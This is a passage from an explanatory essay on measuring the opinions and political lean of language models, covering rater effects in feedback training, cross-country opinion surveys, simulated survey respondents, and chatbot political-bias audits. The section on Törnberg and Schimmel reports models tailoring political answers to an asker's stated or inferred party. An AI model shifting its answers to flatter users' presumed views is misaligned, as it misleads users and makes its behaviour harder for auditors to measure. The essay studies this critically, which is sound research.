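where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. With β = 1, support rises from 50% to 65%, the same as among the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.86 to the tenth power, or nearly 500 to 1, and the model supports the policy 99.8% of the time. A modest majority among raters could therefore both shift a model's views and make them almost unanimous. Text-davinci-003 did typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

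The calculation assumes that raters choose answers based on the opinions the answers express. But OpenAI instructed its raters to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar views.

Little is known about the raters, and most of the information is old. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI surveyed 21 of its raters and found that they were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Santurkar and colleagues describe this group as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. These descriptions are based on very few people. According to *Training language models to follow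 instructions with human feedback* (2022), a satisfaction survey that OpenAI sent with the demographic questions drew 19 replies.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) says that Anthropic's raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Such a group can match the United States fairly well but the rest of the world poorly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that developers' technical reports often explain their choices about raters only partly, or not at all.

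Several results don't fit the idea that models simply take on their raters' opinions. AI21's feedback-trained model matched much the same groups as the base models did. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions their model matched. *Reward Model Perspectives* applied OpinionQA to seven open reward models and found that they agreed most with people from the American South who had less formal education. If raters' preferences made language models answer like liberal, well-educated people, these reward models should have leaned the same way. But none of the seven came from OpenAI, so the finding doesn't rule out such an effect in text-davinci-003.

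Raters' demographics may also matter less than how carefully they answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data changed the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A representative sample of raters could have the same problem if many of them had no settled opinion.

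### Comparisons across countries

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance and, unlike the alignment score, ignores the order of the answer options.

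An Anthropic model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it how someone from a particular country would answer moved its answers towards that country's, sometimes much too far. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave 73.9%, more than double the real share.

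Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) seems to contradict this. In its tests of newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions, changing the language raised the alignment score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 in English to 0.850 in Chinese, and to 0.883 when the prompt also told it to answer as a Chinese person. Both studies could be right, because a model's answers can move closer to Chinese opinion and still be more similar to American opinion. Liu and colleagues also used the survey's official translations, whereas Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the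 questions.

Newer models still lean Western. Although its developer is Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) among 66 countries, and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also found that accuracy varied across countries, and confirmed the main patterns with a second international survey.

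A model can score high on a country simply because that country's answers are typical. Liu and colleagues averaged the human answers from all the countries and calculated how well that average matched each country's answers. The average matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did, even though all three were among the model's better matches. DeepSeek-R1 matched a few developed countries better than the average did, but it matched most countries worse.

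### Option order and even splits

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised the most serious objection to reading opinions from letter probabilities. All 43 models they tested were biased in how often they chose the letter A, and many favoured it even when it was not the first option. Such a model can look certain in any one version of a question but undecided once its answers are averaged over different orders of the options.

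A model that splits its answers evenly among the options still appears to represent some groups better than others. The even split scored 0.83 against the made-up public above, but it would score only 0.63 against a group that divides 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, though it isn't based on information about either group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data. The groups that base models seemed to represent best, such as moderates and people on low incomes, had the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers of any age group or marital status. The models may therefore appear to represent them poorly more because these groups are united than because the corpus has too little of their writing.

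To check whether the order of the options affected their results, Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options shuffled, and the ranking of models and groups stayed largely the same. But they used only one random order for each question, which replaces one position bias with another instead of averaging the bias out.

Free-text answers are a better test because the model doesn't have to choose a lettered option. Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer economic questions from one of OpinionQA's 15 surveys in free text, then used another model to match each answer to an option. The base models' answers tended to be most alike for the same pairs of groups as in the survey, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.75. A model that split its answers evenly among the options for every group could not have produced this result, so newer base models do appear to have learned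 something about group opinion.

### When one option gets nearly all the probability

Chat models have the opposite problem of putting nearly all their probability on one answer. Durmus and colleagues asked the Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose that answer. The model agreed with the American majority, who chose democracy, but still got a poor match. A low score can therefore mean either that a model takes an unpopular position or that it takes a popular one every time.

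One remedy is to have the model estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared this with having the model answer as individuals, for the general public and six groups. Their published distances, converted here to the alignment score, show how much alignment depends on the method.

| Method | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, stating percentages | 0.91 |
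| Three open chat models, stating percentages | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Three open base models, answering as individuals | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Even split | 0.81 |
| Three open chat models, answering as individuals | 0.77 to 0.81 |

The 2023 finding that feedback-trained models matched public opinion less closely than base models thus holds for these newer models, even without lettered options. The chat models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, although the researchers used a setting that makes output more random.

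Stated percentages, though, measure how well a model estimates public opinion, not which views it expresses. A model might correctly estimate that 41% of Americans put the economy first and still argue for democracy every time a user asks. Liu and colleagues also used stated percentages, so GPT-5's average score of 0.86 across 66 countries doesn't show that models have become more representative since text-davinci-003. It may only show that they estimate public opinion more accurately.

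### Matching the average but missing the groups

A perfect score on OpinionQA might be undesirable, because a model that matched the public exactly would also reproduce its prejudices. This is partly why Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match (see the opening section).

A good average can also hide errors about the groups within it. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 on four World Values Survey questions, about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. The models answered as people from up to 687 combinations of country, survey period, age, sex, education, employment and marital status. On a score equivalent to OpinionQA's, the median accuracy over 164 tests was 0.83. Giving every combination the same average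 answer scored between 0.85 and 0.92, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the tests.

da Silva and colleagues also checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey differed most in the models' answers. The median correlation was 0.06, or almost none, far below what Grief-Albert and colleagues found for base models. The choice of groups probably explains much of the difference. Four of the six groups in the Pew test were defined by party or ideology, and Americans' economic opinions follow party closely. The international test divided people by traits that say much less about their views, and it included chat models.

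Training on survey data did not solve the problem. When da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned models on Mexican answers to other questions, the models' average answer for Mexico moved 0.038 closer to the real average on the same scale, but their combined score for representing the groups within Mexico fell by 0.010.

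## Using models in place of survey respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, and fewer people agree to take them than a few decades ago. A model can answer the same questions within hours. In 2023 a team at Brigham Young University published one of the first studies of simulated respondents. The first of the study's three tests cost $29 in GPT-3 fees.

The team also responded to the objection that web text doesn't represent the public. They argued that a model contains many biases rather than the single lean people usually describe. In their view, the model learns each bias from a different group's writing, and a persona prompt can select the right one. Researchers can then take their mix of personas from a representative survey instead of relying on the mix of writers on the web.

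In the made-up population from the opening section, group A writes 60% of the text but makes up only 20% of the people. Suppose the model expresses the view 70% of the time when it answers as a member of A and 30% of the time when it answers as anyone else. Personas in the population's true proportions then give

0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 38%

This matches real opinion, whereas the model would give 54% without a persona. But the method depends on the 70% and 30% figures being right. If outsiders' descriptions of group A led the model to attribute the view to 80% of the group, the total would be 40%. A pollster who checked only the total would see a 2-point error and miss the 10-point error for group A.

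### The original tests on GPT-3

The Brigham Young team set four criteria for trusting simulated respondents. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's traits from its answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt. Traits, opinions and behaviour should relate to one another as they do in human data.

In the first test, GPT-3 took the roles of people from an earlier survey and, as they had done, listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. The team then showed the lists to 2,873 judges, who thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges correctly identified the writer's political allegiance for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

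The second test used personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The question was how each persona had voted for president.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training data ended before the 2020 election. Its answers closely matched individual respondents' votes, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, but the prompts included each person's party and ideology, which are usually enough to predict an American's vote. The match was poor for independents who leaned towards neither party.

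In the third test, GPT-3 received 11 of a person's survey answers and predicted a twelfth. The relationships between answers differed in strength from those in the human data by an average of only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team did not check how often GPT-3 predicted the right answer for a given person.

### Good averages, wrong relationships

In 2023 another group of political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a harder task. They had the model adopt personas based on 7,530 people who had taken the same election survey in 2016 or 2020, and rate 16 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

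The model's average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, but that is a wide margin, roughly 20 points on this scale. The model also ranked the groups in much the same order as people did. However, its simulated answers varied less than the real ones and made partisans look more hostile than they were. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

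The group then used regression to measure how traits such as age, income and religion-neutral demographics relate to the ratings.

The personas also gave each person's race, education and party, but not religion. In 48% of cases, the simulated data showed a significantly different relationship from the human data, and in about a third of those, or about one in seven overall, the direction was reversed.

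Low variation also makes simulated data a poor guide for planning a survey. A researcher relying on the simulated answers would estimate that 33 partisans were enough to detect a change in partisan hostility since 2012, while the estimate from real answers was almost ten times as large. After OpenAI updated the model, the same prompts produced less extreme ratings in July 2023 than in April, so other researchers could not have reproduced the spring results that summer.

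Both studies used models that are now several generations old. One used GPT-3, a base model, and the other used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a chat model. Chat models' answers vary much less, which may explain part of the difference between the studies' results.

### Can a persona beat a lookup table?

A simulated respondent is useful only if it does better than simpler methods. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four chat models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar traits. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the best model and the table each predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, while a standard regression predicted 62.2%. On 16 World Values Survey questions covering 63 countries, the best model predicted 27.7% correctly and the table 38.8%.

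Without such a comparison, a high score can mean very little. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) generated 189,696 simulated profiles for Chile, one for each combination of 1,482 real respondents, two prompts, four models and 16 questions. Three of the models reached 94% accuracy on trust in political parties.

A model could get that score by giving everyone the same answer. If 94% of people give an answer and the model always predicts it, accuracy is 0.94. Precision, weighted by how common each answer is, would then be 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.884. The published figure for all three models is 0.883, and rounding could explain the difference. The models correctly predicted that Chileans distrust parties, but the score isn't evidence that they could distinguish between respondents. When the researchers asked 13 models about the state of the economy,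 on which Chileans were more divided, accuracy was between 44% and 55%.

### Party and country as shortcuts

In the working draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested about 30 models on 30 policy questions from a large 2021 survey of Americans. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched the respondent's actual answer 72% of the time. Always choosing the majority's answer would have been right about 57% of the time, so the model made roughly a third fewer errors. However, the prompts described each respondent's traits, which always choosing the majority's answer does not take into account.

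The models relied heavily on party stereotypes. All of them estimated Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats'. GPT-5 mini's median error, for example, was 11 percentage points for Democrats and 19 for Republicans.

Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do badly on rarer groups such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 are mixed. The model's average error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 30 for all Republicans, but it matched the majority position on only 15 of the 30 policies for Black Republicans, compared with 24 for all Republicans. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites similar evidence from Singapore, where a study found that simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44.

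Even the order of the facts in a persona prompt can affect a model's answers. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the same facts 100 times for 200 respondents, GPT-3.5's estimates of support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues measured how much models exaggerate the importance of a trait, using the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups:

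η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. At 100%, knowing a person's political views would be enough to predict their answer exactly. A researcher relying on the simulation would wrongly conclude that Americans are deeply divided along political lines over banks.

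In international surveys, the country name can play a role similar to that of party in the United States. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small models from 2024 on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When one of them, Qwen 2.5, was given only each person's age and gender, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.03). Adding the country name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding further details about the person did not consistently improve it.

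Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real individuals was below 0.03. An ordinary regression using five demographic traits reached 0.21. Averaging neighbouring countries' survey results ranked countries about as well as the model did, and estimated their actual levels of opinion with less than a third of the model's error.

Some of the model's mistakes came from how the prompt presented the answer scale. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, Qwen ranked the countries almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.82. On that question, low numbers meant agreement, but the prompt showed only the number range. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, most such reversals disappeared. An auditor could easily have concluded from the original error that the model had learned something false about the countries.

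### Flattening

Models flatten a group when they give its members answers that are too similar. In the study of 16 identities described in the opening section, Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per group to each question and sorted them into five categories. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure.

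When asked about life as a non-binary person, for instance, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Human participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random turned its sentences into nonsense before its ideas became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of a group's texts support a policy and a model gives support a probability of *q*. Its average penalty in training is

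−0.7 × ln(*q*) − 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 70%, and more than doubles to 1.39 when *q* is 99%. Pretraining therefore penalizes a model for underrepresenting the minority.

However, the training text may understate how much members of a group differ in their views. A sentence that begins "Catholics think" seldom lists the ways Catholics disagree. A model could reproduce such sentences in the right proportions and still portray Catholics as nearly unanimous. Post-training can then reduce the variety further. One of the four models was trained on conversations with moralising answers removed, and it also understated the variety within groups, so training a model to moralise can't be the only cause. But that model had still been through chat training, so the result doesn't show what a base model would do.

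Chen and colleagues, who use "flattening" to refer to differences between groups, present their findings as its opposite. A model can make people too similar within groups and too different between them at the same time. If every persona in the made-up population gave its group's most common answer, everyone in group A would hold the view and nobody else would. The gap between the groups would grow from 40 points to 100, and the share of the whole population holding the view would fall from 38% to 20%.

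### Misportrayal

Misportrayal means giving an outsider's picture of a group, a problem that the opening section traced to how seldom writers state their own identity.

This affects White people as well as minorities. When models described life as a White person, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention being White, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. On political questions, models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White personas, compared with 32 of 48 for non-binary personas.

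If this explanation is right, adding more writing by a group's members would help only if the model could tell who had written it. Names are one clue, because they often appear beside an author's text. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, though a gap remained. Using names helped less reliably for White personas. These results come from models released by mid-2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

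### Interviewing people first

Defenders of simulation can reply that a few demographic traits give a model too little information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant spent about two hours answering an AI interviewer's questions about their life and views, and also completed several surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions that the researchers had held back.

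| Information about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas barely improved on giving everyone the same answer, even with a recent model. Interviews and survey answers each added about 9 points. Combining the two also roughly halved most of the distortions Park and colleagues measured, including low variation and exaggerated links between opinions and ideology, but it did not improve predictions of how people would behave in economic games played for real money.

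An earlier version of this work became known for a score of 85%, which is accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. That scale makes weak methods look good. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% (59.3% accuracy divided by 79.5% consistency).

The drawback is that someone has to interview each person for two hours. The method has helped predict how those people would answer further questions, but it can't supply the views of people no one has interviewed.

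Existing survey answers are a cheaper source of information. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models 28 answers from each respondent to a Taiwanese election survey and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 14 other questions. Despite the title, both sets of questions came from the same survey. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a conventional statistical method trained on other respondents.

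The gap between the models and the statistical method was widest on the question of whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. The models averaged 23% and the statistical method 56%, even though the prompts included the overall distribution of answers. The models did about as well as the statistical method on the question of which party would best improve welfare, an opinion that follows party loyalty closely.

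### Survey training, base models and mixed samples

Fine-tuning on survey data helps most when the new questions resemble those in the training data. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews and answers, including their answers to the target questions. The model reached 75.2% when it had each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2% when it had demographic traits instead. A statistical method with no language model reached 72.6% using demographic traits and survey answers, so most of the improvement came from knowing more about each person.

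*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on European survey data. On held-out questions from survey series in its training data, about 4.5% of the model's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model. On new questions, two models run by commercial providers were more accurate than the survey-trained model. Da Silva and colleagues found in Mexico that fine-tuning can improve a model's estimate of the national average without improving its estimates for groups within the country.

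Base models give more varied answers than chat models, as Grief-Albert and colleagues found in the test on economic questions described earlier. That test compared groups, so it doesn't show that a base model can predict an individual's answers.

Another proposal is to combine a small human sample with a large simulated one. A pollster might interview 500 people, measure how far the model's answers differ from theirs, and use the difference to correct thousands of simulated answers. The formulas are in the section on checking a model that codes texts. Ku and colleagues consider mixed samples the most promising near-term use, but they did not test one.

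The benefit would depend on how well the model predicts individuals. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of *r*, then even with unlimited simulated answers and an ideal correction,

effective sample = real sample / (1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of 0.6, 500 interviews would be as informative as about 781. With 0.21, which Wang obtained from ordinary regression, they would be as informative as about 523. With 0.03, the correlation for the simulated Europeans, all the extra answers together would add less information than one more interview.

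## Testing chatbots for political slant

Researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents tell it whom to imitate, but most people who ask a chatbot about taxes or the death penalty don't, so they get its default view. In 2026 *The Washington Post* tested which way the default views of six chatbots leaned.

### The newspaper's 30 questions

The Post asked each chatbot 30 political questions, including whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. It told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. It then sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both, and counted those with both as balanced. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

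| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. The results for Arya and Grok are the most surprising, because Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on conservative principles, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones.

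Each of the 30 answers is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by only one answer. The result for GPT-5.5 is much less likely to be luck. It gave 24 left-only answers, one right-only answer and five with both sides. If it had tossed a coin to choose a side for each of the 25 one-sided answers, the chance of picking the left at least 24 times would be less than one in a million. But that calculation assumes that the questions gave both sides an equal chance.

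### Removing the word limit and the fringe questions

A critic repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing parts of the set-up one after another, and used language models to label the new answers. One of these models gave 178 of the Post's original 180 answers the same label as the newspaper had, so the dispute is not about how to apply the labels.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
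|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's writing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No writing instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The critic's first complaint was that hardly anyone asks for political answers in 30 words. The table shows that this limit mattered, since both models gave far fewer one-sided answers when they could write longer ones. The other writing instructions also affected the results, although none of them mentioned politics. One told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, though the measured effect was within the margin of error.

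Still, Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time. The word limit also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 left out the right-leaning argument 24 times and the left-leaning one only once. The Post's test exaggerated how often the models are one-sided in ordinary use, but it showed which side GPT-5.5 kept when it had little space.

The complaint about fringe questions is stronger. Few Republicans want to conquer territory for its resources or ban labour unions, so a chatbot that opposes these ideas isn't siding with Democrats. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That left 95 of GPT-5.5's 150 answers and removed 36 of its 51 left-only answers. But the critic chose the 30% threshold, and a different one would have given a different result.

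The critic also argued that some answers scored as left-leaning reflected the evidence, such as research showing that tariffs tend to do harm. That objection is fair for the tariff question, but it doesn't apply to every answer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, and evidence about whether executions deter murder can't settle whether the state should carry them out. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup polls cited by The Decoder.

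Mentioning both sides doesn't make an answer neutral either. A chatbot could describe each side's case and recommend the left-wing policy every time. When the critic had the same 95 answers scored for any preference, 73% of GPT-5.5's leaned at least somewhat left, compared with 29% of Claude's. The same set of GPT-5.5 answers can therefore be described as 16% slanted or 73% slanted. (The judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models they were judging, although the critic also checked some of the scores by hand.)

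### Forced choices

The Post at least let the chatbots write their own answers. Many earlier studies used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz's makers decide where the centre is, and a model counts as neutral if its answers cancel out.

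Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten chat models the Political Compass Test without requiring them to choose an option. Five gave at most one usable answer. Even the model with the most usable answers, from Mistral, failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Ten of the 12 earlier studies the paper reviewed had used prompts meant to make models pick an option, which turns an even-handed answer into a partisan one.

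Small differences in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 appeared more than twice as left-wing when told to "state" its opinion as when asked how it "perceives" a statement. The two results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same chart in 2020. But GPT-3.5 stayed on the left and libertarian side of the chart with all ten wordings.

When GPT-3.5 wrote free text, such as a blog post, instead of picking a multiple-choice answer, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements and never switched the other way. The multiple-choice format may therefore have encouraged it to agree with any statement. On economic statements, two thirds of the changes moved its answers to the right.

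### A model's guess about who is asking

A chatbot's answer also depends on whom it appears to be talking to. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to between 85% and 93% when it introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat.

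Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an anonymous political quiz as coming from someone who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 especially partisan questions, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time as the one this asker wanted.

This shows that a single score can't describe how a chatbot treats all its users, but it doesn't show that the original lean came from flattering the auditor. The models may have treated the answer they were already inclined to give as the one the asker wanted. "As a conservative Republican" could also have worked as a persona prompt, an instruction to answer in that role. The models that initially leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign of accommodation, but a model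 that starts further left also has further to move when it imitates a conservative.

### Word choice and readers' impressions

No single test seemed sufficient to Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. The report combined four measures:

- whether a model's writing used more of the two-word phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress
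- whether GPT-4o mini judged its policy recommendations to be left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- whether it wrote more warmly about left-wing or right-wing public figures, from a list of 290
- how it scored on three political quizzes, each taken ten times

Each measure has its own neutral point. For the first, it is halfway between the two parties' speeches, and for the second, it is whatever GPT-4o mini labels centrist. The third treats equal warmth toward both sides' politicians as neutral, regardless of what those politicians have done.

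Chat models leaned left on all four methods. This agreement is better evidence than any one result, but the methods have weaknesses. The phrases counted as typical of Democrats include "gun violence" and "minimum wage", which are hard to avoid when writing about those subjects. Still, Rozado found that the phrase count correlated well (0.80) with independent ratings of 48 news outlets. The use of GPT-4o mini as a judge is a greater concern. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. If GPT-4o mini did the same, it would have counted some centrist recommendations as left-wing.

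To rank the models, Rozado converted each result to a standard score and averaged the four:

standard score = (model's result − average result) / standard deviation

A score of zero on this scale means a model is average among those tested, not politically neutral. The ranking can therefore show that one model leans further than another, but not how far either is from the centre. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash ranked as the most biased chat models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced in the Post's test, but both the model and the method had changed, so we can't tell how much Google's chatbot has improved.

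Another approach is to have readers judge the slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. On average, they saw no significant slant in models from Google or DeepSeek.

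This method doesn't rely on a model's or a researcher's idea of the political centre, and the agreement between parties makes the result hard to dismiss as Republican oversensitivity. But it measures people's impressions, and Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study, accepts that an answer may be accurate without seeming neutral, and vice versa.

### Realistic writing requests

When chatbots draft essays, speeches and articles, any slant in the drafts can reach other readers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the *IssueBench* test from requests for such drafts. They searched 1.77 million prompts from real users, extracted 212 political issues and turned the writing requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". They then combined every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue, which produced 2.49 million prompts, and used about a quarter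 of them.

A model labelled each text on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate label for refusals. Texts that gave both sides or took none counted as neutral. When the request was neutral, GPT-4o mini took the same position in at least half its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That position was neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and clearly favourable or critical on the other 111. Some of these 111 positions are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but others are on issues that divide Americans, such as gender-inclusive language, which GPT-4o mini consistently favoured.

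The stronger the model's default position, the harder it was to get the model to argue the opposite. A user who wants an essay against gender-inclusive language may therefore get a weaker one than a user who wants an essay in favour. A test made up only of neutral questions would not detect this difference.

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues also had the views of American voters from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. On a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour), the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The models were more opposed to the death penalty than voters of either party, scoring about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly divided at −0.04. These volunteers are not a representative sample, and the 20 issues cover only part of politics, but a gap this large would probably also appear in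 a more representative poll.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own test in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI decided what counted as neutral, because the scoring follows its published rules for how its models should behave.

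The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Strongly worded liberal prompts made answers less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. The overall score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it can't be compared with a finding that a model leans left.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

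Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines neutrality as equal treatment. It used 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposite political positions, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' and for the Republicans' health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and well argued. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

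Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, which eases some of the suspicion raised by a company grading its own product. The comparison was still unequal, because Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

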